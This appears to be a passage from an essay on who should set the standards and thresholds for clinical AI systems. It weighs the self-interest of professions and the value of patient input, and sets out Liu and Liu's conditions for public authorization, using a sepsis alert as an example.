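The main objection to leaving standards to the professions is that they have often used them to protect themselves. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop selling teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board wasn't immune from competition law. Lebovitz and colleagues cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott on how guarding their know-how helps professions ward off competitors. The radiologists' complaint that labels can't capture their expertise may be true, but one would also expect them to make that complaint about a rival.

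Professions can also leave out what matters to patients without any selfish motive. OMERACT, an international group that agrees on what rheumatology trials should measure, first brought patients into its meetings in 2002. The patients told researchers how much fatigue affected them, and by 2007 the group was recommending that trials of rheumatoid arthritis measure it. Specialists had treated the disease for decades without counting fatigue as a core outcome. AI can preserve such gaps. *TRIAGE* points out that if doctors have underdiagnosed a group of patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate, because the labels contain the same mistakes.

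This is a good argument against letting professions decide alone, but a weak one for leaving the decision to whoever sells or buys the software. Epic has an interest in keeping its customers, and hospitals have an interest in freeing beds. Who should decide also depends on which standard is in dispute. Patients can add little to an argument about whether a shadow on a scan is a fracture, but they can add a great deal about how bad it is to miss one compared with spending an unnecessary week in plaster, a question on which doctors have no special authority.

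### Approval by an institution and authorization by the public

Liu and Liu (2026) go further in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*. They argue that even after a regulator clears a system and a hospital committee approves it, the hospital may still lack a good answer when patients ask what entitles it to sort them this way. Unlike Abiri, they use legitimacy to mean an institution's actual right to exercise power. Approval establishes that the system is safe and legal enough to use. *Public authorization* requires that the people affected can influence how the hospital uses the system, that the hospital can justify its purpose and who bears the burdens, and that the decision stays open to revision.

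Their most useful idea is the *unclaimed decision*, a choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that nobody takes responsibility for justifying in public. The sepsis alert seems to be an example. Epic recommended a range, a committee picked a number within it, and each could point to the other if a patient's family asked why the alert hadn't gone off.

Liu and Liu set three minimum conditions for consequential systems. In a hospital, the people affected by a system must be able to find out that it is in use. They must have a say before the hospital fixes its purpose and terms of use. And someone outside the team that runs it, such as an ethics committee or a patients' body, must be able to trigger a formal review. A system must meet all three conditions, so an accurate system that nobody can challenge would still fail.

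One can object that patients never authorized most of what hospitals do, including the cut-off for high blood pressure, and that elected governments already appoint the regulators. Liu and Liu in effect reply that AI systems can sort whole populations in ways patients can't see or avoid, and they ask for less scrutiny where a use is optional and easy to reverse. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the same reasoning applies to the blood-pressure cut-off. The better conclusion may be that patients should have had more say in such cut-offs too.

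It is harder to know when the public has authorized anything. Liu and Liu say that neither majority support nor a completed checklist is enough, which guards against token consultation but leaves a hospital unsure when it has done what they ask. The public's answer also depends on how the question is asked. Liu and Liu cite two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that deliberated for five days and preferred accuracy to explanations in the health care cases they considered. In the Danish choice experiment, participants gave explanations much more weight than accuracy. Liu and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework, and that it could delay useful systems and favour large hospitals that can afford the process.

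Their conditions are easiest to defend for a shared threshold that no patient can opt out of. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could ask a group of former patients, relatives and nurses how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case, then publish their answer and the resulting threshold. The group wouldn't need to understand the model. Statisticians would still have to check that its probabilities were accurate, since a threshold of 0.10 means little if patients who score 10% develop sepsis 3% of the time. The hospital would also need a contract that lets it change the threshold, because otherwise the group's answer couldn't affect the alerts.
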